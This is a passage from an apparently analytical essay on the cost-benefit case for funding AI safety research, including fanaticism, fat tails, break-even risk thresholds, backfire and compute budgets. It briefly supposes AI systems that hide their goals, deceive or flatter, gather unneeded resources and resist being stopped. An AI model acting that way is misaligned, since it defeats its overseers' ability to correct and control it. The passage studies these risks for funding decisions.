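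For AI safety, Karnofsky's method is most useful for correcting the estimate of how much a program lowers the risk, which is the number with the least evidence behind it. The method can't settle the argument about fanaticism, because it still maximizes expected value after correcting the estimates. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a similar idea. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations of expected value, and they discuss how far this would protect him from the next mugger.

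### How much the case for the far future depends on tiny probabilities

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* tests whether spending on the distant future is still worthwhile under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It compares spending $1 million to produce 10,000 extra years of healthy life in the near term with spending the same amount to reduce the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years.

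To find a lower limit on how much a million dollars would raise humanity's chance of survival, Tarsney supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, that chance would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labor, so it would raise the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

Whether so small a change matters depends on how long it lasts. An unrelated disaster might destroy humanity later anyway, or another civilization might have taken humanity's place if it had died out. Tarsney calls the yearly probability of such events *r*. The results below are from a model where people start to settle other star systems in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light.

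| Value of *r* per year | Value of reducing the risk, relative to the near-term option |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 7,400 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million |

If people never leave Earth, the same figures require *r* to be below about 1 in 80 million. The case for the far future therefore seems to depend on whether humanity will spread through space and how stable it will be.

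Nobody knows either of these things, so an expected-value calculation has to average over the possibilities, and a few extreme ones dominate the average. Tarsney's model assumes 300 million people around each star. In a more extreme scenario, computers powered by a whole star run the equivalent of 10^25 happy lives. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of that scenario makes the average about 3 million times as high. Tarsney concludes that the case for the far future looks strong for people who simply maximize expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

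The conclusion also depends on the pessimistic estimate of 2 in 100 trillion. Tarsney mentions another estimate, that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by a percentage point, or 1 in 10 million per $1 million. At that rate, keeping humanity alive on Earth at its present size for about 17 years would match the expected value of the near-term option, even without counting people in other star systems or simulated minds. So whether the case for safety research requires fanaticism depends more on how effective the research is than on philosophy.

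### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman found that an ordinary cost-benefit calculation can also produce an infinite answer. His *dismal theorem* was about climate change, but the mathematics applies to any catastrophe that could reduce people's consumption almost to zero.

Poor people value an extra dollar more than rich people do. Suppose that each time income halves, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable. We find the expected value of a dollar saved for an uncertain future by multiplying its value at each income level by the probability of that level, then adding the results.

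If each further halving of income is a tenth as likely as the one before, the terms 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on add up to about 1.7. If each is instead a third as likely as the one before, the terms are 1, 1.33, 1.78 and so on, and their total grows without limit. People would then give up almost anything today to guarantee a little income in the worst cases.

A distribution has a *fat tail* when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as the outcomes get more extreme. Weitzman argued that we should expect a fat tail when we have little data, because we can't rule out that the real uncertainty is much greater than it looks. To avoid an infinite total, he limited how bad the worst outcome can be, using something like the value of a statistical life for civilization as a whole. The total is then finite, but it can depend heavily on the limit we choose. He did not conclude that people should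 spend everything they have on the climate.

William Nordhaus, another economist who studies climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the harm has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if death were infinitely bad, since they accept small risks of dying for higher wages or a quicker journey. If any chance of losing all consumption justified unlimited spending, we would also have to spend everything on preventing an asteroid strike, however remote, and we can't spend everything on two dangers. People can also learn more and change their policies before the worst happens.

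Nordhaus is right that the infinite result comes from the assumptions. If each life has a finite value, even the deaths of all Americans are a finite loss, and a small enough chance of those deaths has a small expected loss. His point about learning is weaker for AI than for the climate, because a system that takes control quickly may leave no time to change course. Weitzman is still right that when evidence is scarce, the answer may depend mostly on rare extremes, so an analysis of only the most likely outcomes can badly underestimate the value of prevention.

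### Applying the rules to three probabilities

To compare the rules, suppose that a $1 billion research program would remove a hundredth of the risk that AI causes human extinction. The reduction is 1 in 2,000 if the risk is 5%, 1 in 100,000 if it is 0.1%, and 1 in 100 billion if it is one in a billion. Except where noted, the table counts only Americans alive today, so the program breaks even at a reduction of about 3 in 10 million.

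| Rule | 5% risk | 0.1% risk | One-in-a-billion risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected value. | Fund | Fund | Don't fund |
| Maximize expected value, counting future people who make extinction 10 million times as bad. | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| Ignore catastrophes less likely than 1 in 10,000. | Fund | Fund | Don't fund |
| Ignore any program with less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of making the difference. | Fund | Don't fund | Don't fund |
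| Count future people, but treat extinction as at most 100 times as bad as the deaths of the living. | Fund | Fund | Don't fund |
| Square the chance that the world survives. | Fund | Fund | Don't fund |
| Square the chance of making the difference. | Don't fund | Don't fund | Don't fund |
| Shrink the program's estimated effect a thousandfold. | Fund | Don't fund | Don't fund |
| Treat the loss as unlimited. | Fund at any price | Fund at any price | Fund at any price |

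At 5%, the program passes under eight of the nine rules. It narrowly fails under the ninth, because the square of 1 in 2,000 is 1 in 4 million and the rule requires at least 1 in 3.4 million. So people who disagree about Pascal's mugging can still agree on this program.

If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, whether we can ignore it depends on whether we apply a threshold to that probability or to the amount by which a program reduces it. If we apply it to programs, the result also depends on how we group them. Ten programs that each lower the risk by 1 in 100,000 lower it by 1 in 10,000 together, so a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would exclude each program but allow the whole set. Applied to each separate choice, the same threshold would also exclude fastening a seat belt for a single trip.

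If the risk is one in a billion, only people who count a vast future or treat the loss as unlimited would fund the program, so the decision depends on the dispute about fanaticism. It also depends on the threshold below which probabilities are ignored. Under Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, even a 1-in-100-billion reduction in risk would count. Anyone who estimates the risk at one in a billion should also allow for errors in the argument, since even a one-in-a-million chance that the true risk is 1% would add ten times the original estimate.

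If we count only living Americans and maximize expected value, the program is worth funding whenever the risk is above about 3 in 100,000. The median skeptic in the 2023 forecasting project put the risk of a slightly broader outcome at 0.12%, about 40 times that threshold. Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million is about 1/150 of the threshold. For someone who shares his estimate, the case for this program depends on how much weight to give distant generations and very small chances of helping them.

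## Deciding how much safety research to fund

A funder must estimate how much a particular grant would lower the risk, whichever rule it adopts for small probabilities. It must also allow for the chance that the research does harm, and consider what else the money could do.

### Evaluating a $100 million program

Suppose the US government is considering a $100 million research program on detecting AI systems that hide their goals. We consider only a catastrophe that kills everyone, and count only the American lives lost, valued at $3.4 quadrillion in total. To break even, the program must lower the probability of that catastrophe by about 3 in 100 million ($100 million divided by $3.4 quadrillion).

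The calculation needs six inputs. The numbers here are only an illustration.

1. *Baseline risk.* Without the program, the chance of the catastrophe is 2%.
2. *Share of the risk addressed.* Hidden goals account for 20% of that risk. In the other cases, people can see the danger but fail to deal with it.
3. *Chance of success.* There is a 10% chance that the program produces a working method. If it does, companies use the method widely enough to remove 5% of the risk from hidden goals.
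4. *What would happen without the money.* There is a 75% chance that somebody else would develop the same method in time, so only a quarter of the benefit counts.
5. *Backfire.* For now, assume that the research can't increase the risk.
6. *Cost.* The program costs $100 million.

The reduction in risk is

0.02 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.000005

or 5 in a million, about 170 times what the program needs to break even. On average it saves 1,700 American lives, worth $17 billion.

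The benefit of a grant depends on what would happen without it, which is easy to overlook. A company may already plan to pay for the work, or the grant may draw researchers away from equally useful safety projects. If there were a 99% chance that somebody else would do the same work in time, the benefit would fall from $17 billion to $680 million.

### When the size of the risk changes the decision

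At a baseline risk of 2%, the $100 million program breaks even if it removes about 1.5 millionths of the risk. At a baseline of one in a million, it has to remove about 3% of the risk. If the baseline is below about 1 in 34 million, the program would not be worth its cost even if it removed the whole risk.

The program in the example removes 0.025% of the risk, however large the risk is.

| Baseline risk | Share of the risk the program must remove to break even | Expected benefit if it removes 0.025% |
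|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00006% | $43 billion |
| 2% | 0.00015% | $17 billion |
| 0.12% | 0.0025% | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | $85 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3% | $850,000 |
| 1 in 5 million | 15% | $170,000 |

The program is worth its cost if the baseline risk is above about 1 in 8,500. Carlsmith's 5% and the median skeptic's 0.12% are both well above that, so people with these estimates could disagree about every step in the chain and still agree to fund the program. Lowering the probability of one step from 80% to 20% would reduce a total risk estimate of 2% to 0.5%, and the expected benefit would still be more than $4 billion.

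A skeptic has to reduce the 2% by a factor of about 170 to reverse the decision, and serious doubts about two steps can do that. Thorstad's probabilities for two of Carlsmith's premises were 400 and 80 times lower than Carlsmith's, and Thorstad's overall estimate of 1 in 5 million is far too low to justify this program.

Jackson and colleagues warn that most analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still qualitative, which makes them hard to use for prioritizing safeguards. For this grant, though, a funder only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below 1 in 8,500.

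Disagreement about how much the research would help matters as much as disagreement about the chain of argument, because the program's expected benefit is proportional to the probability of catastrophe times the share of that risk the research would remove. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should still reject the program if they think it would remove less than about 1.5 parts in 10 million of that risk.

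The risk and the share of it that the program removes may also depend on each other. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the risk is 3.9% and the program removes 0.005% of it. If it is easy, the risk is 0.1% and the program removes 0.045% of it. The averages are still 2% and 0.025%, but the expected reduction is only 1.2 in a million instead of 5 in a million, because the program removes a larger share when the risk is smaller. The program could instead remove a larger share when the problem is hard, if companies would solve an easy one without the grant.

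### When safety research increases the risk

Safety research can also make AI more useful and so speed up the development of dangerous systems. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and helped make chatbots commercially successful.

In the example, the program lowers the risk by 5 in a million before accounting for any backfire. The table shows how large a backfire would have to be to cancel that benefit.

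| Chance that the program backfires | Increase in risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.005 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.001 percentage points |

A small speedup in AI development could make the program harmful overall. Suppose each extra year of preparation lowers the risk by half a percentage point, so that each lost day raises it by about 14 in a million. A 10% chance that the program brings dangerous AI forward by four days would then be enough. The 10% should be the chance that the grant itself causes this speedup. If somebody else would have done the same research anyway, most of its side effects would have happened without the grant.

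A high baseline risk doesn't justify a program like this. If the program has a 10% chance of raising the risk by more than 0.25% of its present level, the expected harm exceeds the 0.025% benefit whether the baseline is 2% or one in a million, though the harm is larger at 2%. So the funder could not decide whether to go ahead by settling the dispute about the chain.

It is often hard to tell whether safety research also improves AI capabilities. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their computing power, and that any work with a positive effect on capabilities count as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err towards counting harmless work as capabilities research, because they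 think the boundary is too fuzzy to measure perfectly. Both proposals are for slowing AI development, where companies have a reason to disguise what they are doing. A funder that applied the same rule to grants would reject research with large safety benefits and a trivial effect on capabilities, so it should estimate both effects instead.

### Current spending

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI laboratories rarely publish such figures. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public should be able to track them.

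It covers one company for one week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. It may also understate the effort put into safety research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that such research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half to three-quarters of that went to research and development, the 6% used for safety work came to roughly $300 million to $450 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, so the same share would have been about $250 million for the whole year. At the 2026 rate, a $100 million program would equal three weeks to a month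 of Anthropic's spending on safety computing.

By some standards, 6% is low. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on aligning superintelligence. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Public figures for governments and foundations are harder to compare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute awarded grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects to protect society from AI risks. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to several causes, including technical work on resilience to AI. The pledge is not a figure for one year's spending, and nobody outside the foundation can tell how much of it will go to safety.

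All of this is small compared with total investment in AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026, or about $100 million every 75 minutes. The contrast doesn't prove that safety research needs more money, because that depends on what additional funding would achieve.

### What safety research has achieved

Researchers can reduce failures they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten such failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents reduced these failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

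It is less clear how far results like these carry over to other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior on a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although the training was quite different from the test. Training the models on cases like those in the test also improved their test scores, but not their results in separate audits. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

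A funder can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose research halves the rate of a type of failure that accounts for 20% of the risk. If the result carried over fully to far more capable systems, it would remove 10% of the total risk. At a baseline risk of 2%, a $100 million program would break even with a 1-in-68,000 chance that the result carries over. At a baseline of one in a million, it would need a 29% chance. The evidence so far might be enough for someone who already thinks the risk is substantial, but it is too weak to justify the program at a baseline of one in a million.

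Funders would have better evidence if researchers tested their methods on models, tasks and situations they had not used to develop them. If a method developed on small models still worked on models a hundred times larger, a funder would have much more reason to expect it to work on later systems than if it had only lowered the score on the test that guided the research.

### How much more money can buy

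The first dollars spent on safety research may achieve far more than later ones. Gan's model of how a laboratory should divide its computing power shows how sharply returns could fall. The earlier example from this model assumed a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The table assumes 75% and varies how much service customers give up to free computing power for safety research.

| Services customers give up | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction per 1% of services, since the previous row |
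|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 51% | 2.1 points |
| 34.5% | 36% | 0.65 points |
| 69.1% | 30% | 0.17 points |

Each sacrifice in the last row achieves about a twelfth as much as one in the 11.5% row. These figures depend on a curve that Gan assumed, in which half of what a laboratory learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power and the rest grows with the square root of the share of computing power it devotes to safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan set the overall effectiveness of research using the AI Futures Project's judgment that requiring developers to make a case that their systems were safe would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Treating that requirement as a year's pause was Gan's own assumption.

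Early safety research also does more in the model, because it protects against every danger that comes later. If customers give up the same 11.5% but the laboratory keeps its safety share constant, the chance of catastrophe is 58% instead of 51%. A funder may therefore do better to spend a fixed budget soon than to spread it evenly, if good projects are ready.

A $100 million grant can't relieve a shortage of computing power at the leading companies, since Anthropic alone spends more than that on computing and infrastructure in a day. Researchers elsewhere could use the grant to buy a useful amount of computing power, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These researchers may have more trouble getting access to the companies' unreleased models.

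Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that AI agents may ease a shortage of researchers, but somebody still has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. If judgment is scarce, doubling the budget may mostly produce more proposals that nobody has time to assess.

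### Other uses of the money

A program can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of money. Suppose a foundation values lives equally everywhere, and the best health charities can save a life for $5,000. With $100 million, they would save 20,000 people. At a baseline risk of 2% in a world of 8 billion people, the detection program would save an average of 40,000, or one for every $2,500. At a baseline of 1%, the two options would save the same number on average. At the median skeptic's 0.12%, the program would save an average of only 2,400, and the foundation should choose the health charities.

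The dispute about the chain therefore matters much more to this foundation than to a US agency that only has to show that benefits exceed costs. A 0.12% risk is ten times the minimum that would justify funding by the agency, but only about an eighth of the minimum for the foundation.

Critics also argue that safety money would do more good if spent on the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a related complaint as the Distraction Argument. According to this argument, talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms because it attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and leads politicians to concentrate on future systems.

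Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk caused the rise in investment, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They add that more investment could pay for work on both present and future problems, which answers the claim that the two concerns must compete for attention. But a funder who spends $100 million on one program can't spend it on another, so they still have to compare what each would achieve.

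Suppose $100 million spent on checking medical AI for errors would save 100 American lives, worth $1 billion. By the measure used for the detection program, the two programs would be equally good at a baseline risk of 0.12%. For a funder who thinks the risk is much lower, the medical program would be better. Many of AI's present harms, such as loss of privacy and unfair treatment, don't kill anyone. The value of a statistical life leaves these out, so the comparison also depends on how much weight the funder gives them.

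### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Resilience is the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. If so, there is time to strengthen the institutions that would have to cope with them.

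Resilience has two advantages for a funder that doubts the multi-step argument for an AI catastrophe. A power grid with good backups limits the damage from a runaway AI system, a human hacker or a storm, so the money isn't wasted if AI never develops dangerous goals. Backups also do little to speed up AI, so funding them is less likely to backfire seriously.

In the five-step chain, resilience mainly makes the last two steps less likely, since it helps people stop an AI system from taking resources and survive if it does. So it is worth much less to someone who thinks a far more capable system with the wrong goals would defeat almost any defense. Resilience is also more expensive to spread than research. Research can produce a method that every company can copy, but each region has to buy its own backup equipment, and $100 million would pay for only a small part of what a national power grid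 needs.

Funders could also adjust the balance as the risk changes. The Institute for Progress proposes setting thresholds for the risk from automated AI research. If AI crosses a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources into making that research safer, increasing resilience, or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

### Choosing when people disagree

Suppose a funder finds two estimates of the AI risk, 2% and one in a million, equally credible. The funder can spend $100 million on detection research or on backups for power grids. The backups would prevent $300 million of damage from ordinary blackouts and also remove 0.005% of the AI risk.

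| Program | Benefit if the risk is 2% | Benefit if it is one in a million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection research | $17 billion | $850,000 | $8.5 billion |
| Grid backups | $3.7 billion | $300 million | $2 billion |

A funder that maximizes expected value chooses the research, even though there is an even chance that it achieves almost nothing.

A second approach is to give each view part of the budget. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has done this under the name *worldview diversification*. Its co-founder Karnofsky (2016) described it as putting significant resources behind each worldview that the foundation finds highly plausible. Here, the funder might spend $50 million on each program, giving up some expected value to do some good under both views.

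If research has diminishing returns, dividing the budget may not sacrifice any expected value. Suppose the first $50 million of research does nine-tenths of the good that $100 million would do. The second $50 million would then be worth an average of $850 million if spent on research, but about $1 billion if spent on backups, so dividing the budget would also maximize expected value. It is still hard to decide how much each view should get. Giving each view an equal share seems fair, but anyone could then increase the skeptics' share by splitting their position into two slightly different ones.

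A funder could instead look for robust work, meaning work that does well under many assumptions. Only the backups pass the cost-benefit test under both views. But a funder could also define the robust choice as the one that keeps its largest possible regret small, which favors research. If it chooses research and the skeptics are right, it loses the $300 million of benefit from the backups. If it chooses backups and the risk is 2%, it loses $13.3 billion.

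Finally, the funder could pay to learn more before deciding. If it learned which view was right, it would choose research in one case and backups in the other, for an average benefit of $8.65 billion. That is $150 million more than choosing research now, so even a perfect answer about the size of the risk is worth at most $150 million here.

### What to study first

Information is valuable only if it could change a decision. Suppose the research program is equally likely to lower the risk by 5 in a million or, by speeding up AI, to raise it by 4 in a million. If the funder pays for it without knowing which, the expected net benefit is $1.6 billion. If the funder could find out first and cancel a harmful program, the expected net benefit would rise to almost $8.5 billion. Knowing the program's effect in advance is therefore worth nearly $7 billion, far more than the $150 million value of learning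 the size of the risk.

Gan's model gives a similar result for a different reason. Gan compares 13 assumptions about how safety research works. A regulator that fixes the division of computing power without knowing which assumption is true can end up with a risk 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed regulator would. The regulator could eliminate this gap by learning whether safety research also advances AI, because that affects how much more computing power it can give to safety research. Learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce the gap.

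Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, meaning how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe. Productivity matters much more to a regulator that has promised to meet a deadline. In one scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no AI milestone by more than a year.

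Without new safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. On Gan's central assumption, that takes about 17 months if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety. Development can last at most 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

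Gan's strategy is to do safety research first and then resume development with more computing power. If research is barely productive enough for this to work, customers lose 13% of five years' services, and an 8% chance of catastrophe remains. If the regulator had good evidence that research was as productive as in Gan's central assumption, this loss could fall to 4.1%.

The same method shows which step of the chain is most worth studying. Suppose the five steps have the probabilities below, for an overall risk of 2%, and the decision is whether to delay AI development by a year. In the earlier example about better medicine, a delay was worthwhile only if it lowered the risk by more than 0.15 percentage points. If the delay would remove a twentieth of the risk, it is worthwhile only when the risk is above 3%.

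| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Total risk if a study confirms the step | Value of settling the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 90% | 2.2% | None |
| Far greater capability | 70% | 2.9% | None |
| Goals that call for unlimited resources | 20% | 10.1% | 0.07 percentage points |
| Failure to stop it | 40% | 5.0% | 0.04 percentage points |
| Catastrophic loss | 40% | 5.0% | 0.04 percentage points |

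Confirming either of the first two steps would leave the estimated risk below 3%, so the decision about the delay would not change. Confirming the step about goals would raise the estimate to 10.1%. The delay would then lower the risk by 0.5 points, which is 0.35 points more than it needs to be justified. The chance of confirming that step is 20%, so finding out whether it holds is worth 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.07 points.

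A real study would rarely settle a question completely, and some questions are easier to investigate than others. Researchers can already test whether AI agents gather money and computing power they don't need, but they can't observe people trying to stop a system that doesn't exist. This is another reason to study goals first. If all American lives are valued at $3.4 quadrillion, 0.07 percentage points is worth about $2.4 trillion. A $100 million study of AI goals would therefore pay for itself if it had a better than 1-in-24,000 chance of settling the question in time and the government would act on the answer.
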